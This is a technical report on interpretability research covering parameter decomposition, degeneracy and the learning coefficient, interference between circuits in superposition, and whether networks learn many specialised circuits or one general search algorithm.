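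To test whether the components had a clear meaning, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On Gemma, the language model succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the new method's components and 20 per cent with VPD's. Adding the local training signal to VPD improved its components, but they remained worse than the new method's.

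The new method gives less evidence about modularity than these scores suggest. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's losses for making components independently removable, because those losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They also chose the number of components in advance (24,576 for the GPT-2 matrix and 36,864 for each of the others), so these numbers don't show how many circuits the matrices contain.

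Their measure of overlap gives some information about interaction. On Gemma, the average overlap between the words that activated two components was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for VPD. But on average only 32 of the 36,864 components are active at a time, so the overlap would be about 0.0004 if they were equally common and independent. Differences in how common the components are could explain some of the gap between 0.0004 and 0.03, but correlations probably explain some too. Those correlations matter because circuits that tend to be active together lose the most degeneracy to interference, as in the example network.

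### Missing redundant circuits

Parameter decomposition can also miss a kind of degeneracy that matters to the theory. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) warns that when either of two circuits is enough to produce the right answer, the loss that encourages using few components would probably cause one of them to be marked as unimportant. This could happen when both feed a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and the softmax is already near its limit.

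The paper tests a variant of the method that decomposes only the parts needed for a chosen type of text and puts everything else in the leftover. In a toy model with deliberately redundant circuits, the decomposition missed many of them, and their equivalents stayed in the leftover. A decomposition for two Python data libraries seemed to capture all the relevant computation, but there were preliminary signs that one for CSS, a language for styling web pages, had missed some redundant parts.

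Redundancy can be a form of degeneracy. Let a and b be the strengths of the two circuits, where either circuit is enough on its own at strength 1. A simple loss for this case is (1 − a)²(1 − b)², which is the cross-shaped landscape from the start of the report with its centre moved to a = b = 1. When both circuits work, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. An account that includes only one circuit leaves out this interaction.

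The local loss landscape method has a related limitation. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, it looks for sparse directions by reconstructing gradients of the change in output instead of reconstructing the weights. At the centre of the cross, the gradient is zero in every direction, so it contains no information about the interaction.

### Degeneracy of individual attention heads

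None of these methods estimates the learning coefficient λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates it for individual parts of a transformer, using two refinements of the usual estimate. The weight-refined version varies only one component's weights, and the data-refined version uses a chosen set of inputs instead of the full training data.

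The attention heads of two-layer transformers had similar coefficients early in training, but the coefficients diverged later. By the end, heads that carry out simple algorithms, such as bracket matching or induction (finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it), had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common word sequences. The complexity of a component therefore depends on what it computes, even among components of the same size.

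These networks have attention layers but no layers of ordinary neurons, so they can't show how sharing neurons affects λ. Their heads also may not be the right units. In the decomposed language model, attention subcomponents typically spanned several heads, and a coefficient for one head would mix parts of several mechanisms.

The data-refined version could be more useful for circuits in superposition. In the example network, a leak between two circuits counts towards λ only if both are active on some of the data. An estimate of λ on text that uses only one circuit would therefore exclude the leak, and comparing it with an estimate on text that uses both would help to isolate the leak's effect. The comparison would need care, because changing the data also changes how much each circuit matters on its own.

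### The size of interference in language models

Some interference is unavoidable in any model with many more directions than dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which chooses between more than 128,000 words and word fragments using a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The mean squared overlap of N directions of equal length in d dimensions is at least

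(N/d − 1) / (N − 1)

With these numbers, the typical overlap is at least 0.015. If 100 unrelated directions are active at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is about 0.15 times the strength of one signal.

This only estimates the scale for one layer. The directions in a real network aren't spread evenly, and Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between related words can exceed the minimum and still help the model. Interference also depends on the input, and an attacker can construct inputs that combine features in ways ordinary text never does.

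The interference that matters most for modularity is between circuits, and there seems to be no published measurement of its size in a language model. The closest is the increase in loss when VPD removes unimportant subcomponents, but this combines interference with other errors. A network in superposition can also correct errors before they reach the output, so measuring only the output would miss the interference inside the network.

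### Measuring interaction and degeneracy together

No result yet combines measurements of interaction and degeneracy. The Local Interaction Basis removes some degenerate directions and then measures interactions, but Apollo Research didn't use it to estimate λ. VPD finds components and roughly measures their interactions. The refined coefficient measures the degeneracy of one component with the others held fixed.

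The theory behind VPD's frequency loss estimates how precisely a computer must store each subcomponent. If a change of size δ raises the loss by an amount proportional to δⁿ whenever the subcomponent is important, the number of bits needed grows as (1/n) log₂ of the number of uses. For a single direction, 1/n equals λ, so the theory is relevant to degeneracy. But the derivation assumes every subcomponent has the same n, so it can't show whether some are more degenerate than others.

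Because λ adds for independent parts, one could test whether components A and B interact by estimating λ three times, letting only A vary, then only B, and then both. If they don't interact, the third value is the sum of the first two. The simple landscapes used earlier show how an interaction can change the third value.

| Relationship between A and B | λ with only A free | λ with only B free | λ with both free |
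|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected, with loss a² + b² | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Interfering, with loss a²b² | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Compensating, with loss (ab − 1)² | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first two rows are measured at a = b = 0 and the last at a = b = 1. When λ for both components together exceeds the sum of their separate values, free directions in the two components interfere, which separate modules avoid according to the modularity argument. When it is lower than the sum, one component can compensate for changes in the other.

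Testing every pair isn't practical, since 9,972 subcomponents form about 50 million pairs. The test could instead use the pairs that score highest on the interaction measure, with random pairs for comparison. It would also have to cover large groups of components, because leaks that are each below the cutoff can exceed it together.

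## Does superposition favour many specialised circuits over one general algorithm?

The decomposed language model consists of thousands of components, each important on only a few inputs. Such a network might handle its task with many special-purpose rules, or it might run one general procedure, such as a search that tries out possible actions and picks the one that best serves a goal. The difference matters for AI safety because the same search could serve many goals, so a small error in the goal could redirect everything the network does. A collection of rules has no single part where an error would have that effect.

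Arguments from degeneracy are relevant to whether training produces many specialised circuits or one general algorithm. Specifying how to search takes less information than listing the right action for every situation, so a search might be the simpler solution and fill more of parameter space. *Deep learning as program synthesis* supports the general algorithm, hypothesising that deep learning works by searching for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes the inference from simplicity to search. Evolution had to compress its designs to fit them into a small genome, but neural networks have far more parameters than they need. A bias towards simplicity might therefore decide the outcome only in some domains. Superposition affects this dispute because it loosens another limit, the number of neurons.

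### How often a circuit runs

The rough limit on how many circuits fit in superposition is inversely proportional to the square of z, the number active at once. In the example network, the limit is 15,625 circuits if two are active and 625 if ten are. If 16 are active, the limit is 244, which is fewer than the 250 circuits that fit on separate neurons and can all run at once.

The typical error, √(zT)·d/D, gives more realistic numbers. Keeping it at 0.13, as in the example network, requires z·T = 1,000. If all circuits are active equally often, this product determines how many fit.

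| How often each circuit is active | Circuits active at once | Circuits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 input in 63 | 4 | 250 |
| 1 input in 250 | 2 | 500 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

At this level of error, superposition helps only if circuits run on fewer than about one input in 63.

A real network would hold both common and rare circuits. Suppose the example network, with 500 circuits and two active at once, needs one more circuit of width 4 that runs on every input. Having it share neurons with the others raises the number active at once to three and the typical error from 0.126 to 0.155. Giving it four neurons of its own leaves 996 for the others and raises their error only to 0.127. By the same calculation, a new circuit should get its own neurons if it runs on more than about 1.2 per cent of inputs. This prediction follows from the error formula, and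 nobody seems to have tested it in a trained network.

The parts of a general algorithm serve every case it handles, so they would often be active too frequently to share neurons. But a general algorithm need not run all the time. A search that the network uses only for planning problems could be active rarely enough to share them.

### What packing does not save

In a hypothetical network with layers of 10,000 neurons, each input belongs to one of a task's separate cases. A specialised circuit of width 4 handles one case and uses 16 weights per layer. A general circuit of width 400 handles every case, runs on every input and uses 160,000 weights per layer. Both widths are invented for illustration.

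| Cases | Weights per layer in special circuits | Neurons needed without sharing | Do the special circuits fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | Yes, on separate neurons |
| 5,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | Only in superposition |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | Only in superposition |
| 25,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | Only in superposition, near the limit the rotation test suggests |

If complexity is roughly half the number of weights that matter, the specialised circuits are simpler than the general one below 10,000 cases and more complex above that. Superposition doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces the number of neurons the circuits need but not the number of parameters.

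Superposition changes the outcome most between 2,500 and 10,000 cases. In that range, the specialised circuits are simpler than the general one, but they don't fit on separate neurons. Without superposition, the network would have to learn the general circuit or leave some cases unhandled. Above 10,000 cases, superposition makes the specialised circuits possible, but the general circuit is still simpler.

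The table leaves out the connections that must stay near zero in each solution. If unrelated circuits run in the same layers, the 10,000 special circuits have 40,000 neurons whose connections to those unrelated circuits can matter, while the general circuit has 400. As the loss cutoff goes to zero, counting these connections makes the general circuit look even simpler by comparison. At a larger cutoff, most of the special circuits' connections no longer count because those circuits run so rarely, but the general circuit's connections still do.

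### Shared parts, chains and scarce data

Specialised circuits can share subroutines, which greatly reduces the number of weights they need. Suppose the 25,000 cases form families of 100, and the circuits in each family can share 12 of their 16 weights per layer. Each family then needs 12 shared weights and 400 separate ones per layer, or 412 instead of 1,600. The 250 families together need 103,000 weights per layer, fewer than the general circuit's 160,000.

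The part that a family of circuits shares runs whenever any of those circuits does. In a family of 100, it runs on one input in 250, which is still rare enough for superposition. In a family of 1,000, it runs on one input in 25 and would work better with its own neurons. The more the specialised circuits share, the more they resemble a general algorithm and the less superposition helps them.

The simple count also fails when circuits are chained in series. Apollo Research gives the example of the image classifier InceptionV1, where detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs feed a detector for dogs facing either way. If 100 circuits each recognise a type of situation and 100 later circuits each produce a type of response, 200 circuits can cover 10,000 combinations. The actual saving is smaller because specifying the connections between circuits also takes information.

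A general algorithm that repeats one step can need more weights than you would expect from the table. A network that processes its input once, layer by layer, needs new weights for every repetition, so ten steps of search need ten times as many weights as one. A recurrent network, or a language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back, can use the same weights each time.

The comparison also assumes enough data for the general circuit's accuracy to outweigh its λ. Suppose that handling a case correctly lowers the loss on that input by 1, and that the 1,000 most common of the 25,000 cases make up half of all inputs. Counting one layer, each special circuit adds 8 to λ and the general circuit adds 80,000. According to the free energy formula, special circuits for the common cases become worthwhile after about 195,000 data points, and the general circuit replaces them after about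 2.1 million. Between those points, the formula favours 1,000 special circuits that ignore the rarer cases. The error bound in *From SLT to AIT* involves the same trade-off, since accuracy matters more relative to description length as the data grow.

Scarce data favours special circuits here only because some cases are much more common than others. If all 25,000 cases were equally common, the general circuit would become worth learning after about 1.1 million data points and the special ones after about 3 million. Superposition isn't involved either, because 1,000 circuits of width 4 fit on separate neurons.

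### The low-hanging fruit prior

Bayesian learning compares finished solutions, whereas gradient descent has to reach one from a random start. According to the low-hanging fruit prior, an idea from a 2023 research project, a network learns whichever simple circuit lowers the loss next and then builds on it, even if a simpler overall solution exists.

Suppose one algorithm consists of two circuits with ten parameters each, and each circuit lowers the loss by itself. A second algorithm needs only 15 parameters, but the loss doesn't fall until all 15 are right. The second is simpler, but the first is easier to find. If every parameter had two possible values and training were random guessing, there would be 1,024 combinations to try for each ten-parameter circuit and 32,768 for the second algorithm.

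To test the idea, the project trained a network on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to determine the correct label. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates.

The researchers had expected that removing one circuit while keeping the other would leave the loss unchanged, as on the arms of the cross-shaped landscape. Gradient descent would then tend to stop once it had learned one circuit. But removing either circuit raised the loss, because the two were not fully redundant. The landscape looked like sloping canyons that meet where both circuits work, so after learning the first circuit, gradient descent can lower the loss further by learning the second. A separate network that learned modular addition fitted this idea less well. Its circuits often formed in pairs or triples, which would be rare if the network learned them independently,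 one at a time.

In their 2024 work for Apollo Research, Bushnaq and Mendel hoped to unite this idea with singular learning theory. Their construction shows that a network can hold many sparse circuits, but they didn't know whether training favours learning them or whether real data are sparse in the right way. Nobody seems to have published the combined theory.

The informal sketch *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* comes closest. It treats a network as a bucket of circuits, each with a complexity and an amount by which it reduces the error. Complexity divided by error reduction gives the circuit's learning coefficient, and the inverse is its efficiency. Gradually adding noise to a trained network removes the least efficient circuits first. The order in which training learns circuits depends much more on complexity, with the simplest learned first. In modular addition,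 circuits that memorise single answers are simple but inefficient. In an experiment, the network learned these circuits first and lost them first when noise was added.

For the 25,000 cases, the sketch suggests that training and Bayesian learning would favour different circuits. Per unit of average loss removed, a special circuit for a common case adds 16,000 to λ, the general circuit 80,000 and a special circuit for a rare case 384,000. Bayesian learning would therefore learn the common special circuits first, then the general one, and would not learn the rare special ones. Training would learn special circuits of both kinds first, because each has a λ of only 8.

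Superposition could matter more for training than for Bayesian learning. If circuits used separate neurons, the network would run out of room after 2,500 specialised circuits, and training could lower the loss further only by replacing some of them or finding a more general algorithm. In superposition, training could keep adding circuits that each add little complexity. This is an inference from the sketch and the capacity estimates, and according to the sketch, complexity and accuracy do not determine what a network learns. For example, a network learns a term in a polynomial much faster if the term extends one it already knows.

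### The case for special circuits

The main evidence on this side is that gradient descent has difficulty finding compact solutions. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, discusses how closely training resembles an ideal learner that prefers short programs. Vaintrob argues that which solutions training can find matters more than which is simplest, and that the solution it finds will often be more modular than the best one. His example is parity, the task of reporting whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1. A short program can do this, but gradient descent provably can't find it efficiently.

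According to Hänni, networks that learn group operations, which generalise modular addition, appear to add up the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance, until the correct answer stands out from the noise. If this holds more widely, a network can generalise well without one general algorithm. *clarifying mesa optimization* similarly predicts that language models playing chess apply heuristics rather than run an internal search.

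None of this evidence depends on superposition. It suggests that training favours circuits the network can learn separately, and superposition gives the network room for more of them.

### The case for a general algorithm

*A circuit prior in NN-bayes* presents a result that a network of any size needs only a modest amount of data to learn a function that some small circuit can compute. The result is for Bayesian learning, and it holds for certain priors and with other caveats. In the earlier example, it favours the general circuit once there are enough cases, and superposition doesn't change that. But the result doesn't cover gradient descent, which can behave very differently from Bayesian learning, as parity shows.

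Gradient descent itself might also favour general solutions. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, propose that when the gradients of different examples overlap, training finds solutions that those examples share, and that such solutions generalise. They report that this helps explain how circuits emerge in language models. On this account, a shared subroutine has an advantage over specialised circuits because training on any example that uses it improves it. John Wentworth, replying to the argument against inner search, adds that some heuristics are general-purpose and that search has a recursive structure.

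Training might also replace special circuits after the network has learned them. In a reply to Hebbar (2022), *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Quintin Pope points to his hypothesis that gradient descent favours general circuits, though he is not certain of it. He uses it to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise much later. One obstacle is that removing a special circuit lowers accuracy until its replacement works. Weight decay may help, because it favours circuits that produce the same output with smaller weights.

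Superposition does not appear to weaken the pressure from weight decay towards a general circuit. With five copies of each neuron, the construction spreads a circuit weight w over 25 positions of size w/5. Their squares add up to w², the same as for a single weight on separate neurons. Weight decay therefore penalises 25,000 circuits in superposition about as much as 25,000 separate ones, and it would still favour a general circuit that did the same job with a smaller sum of squared weights.
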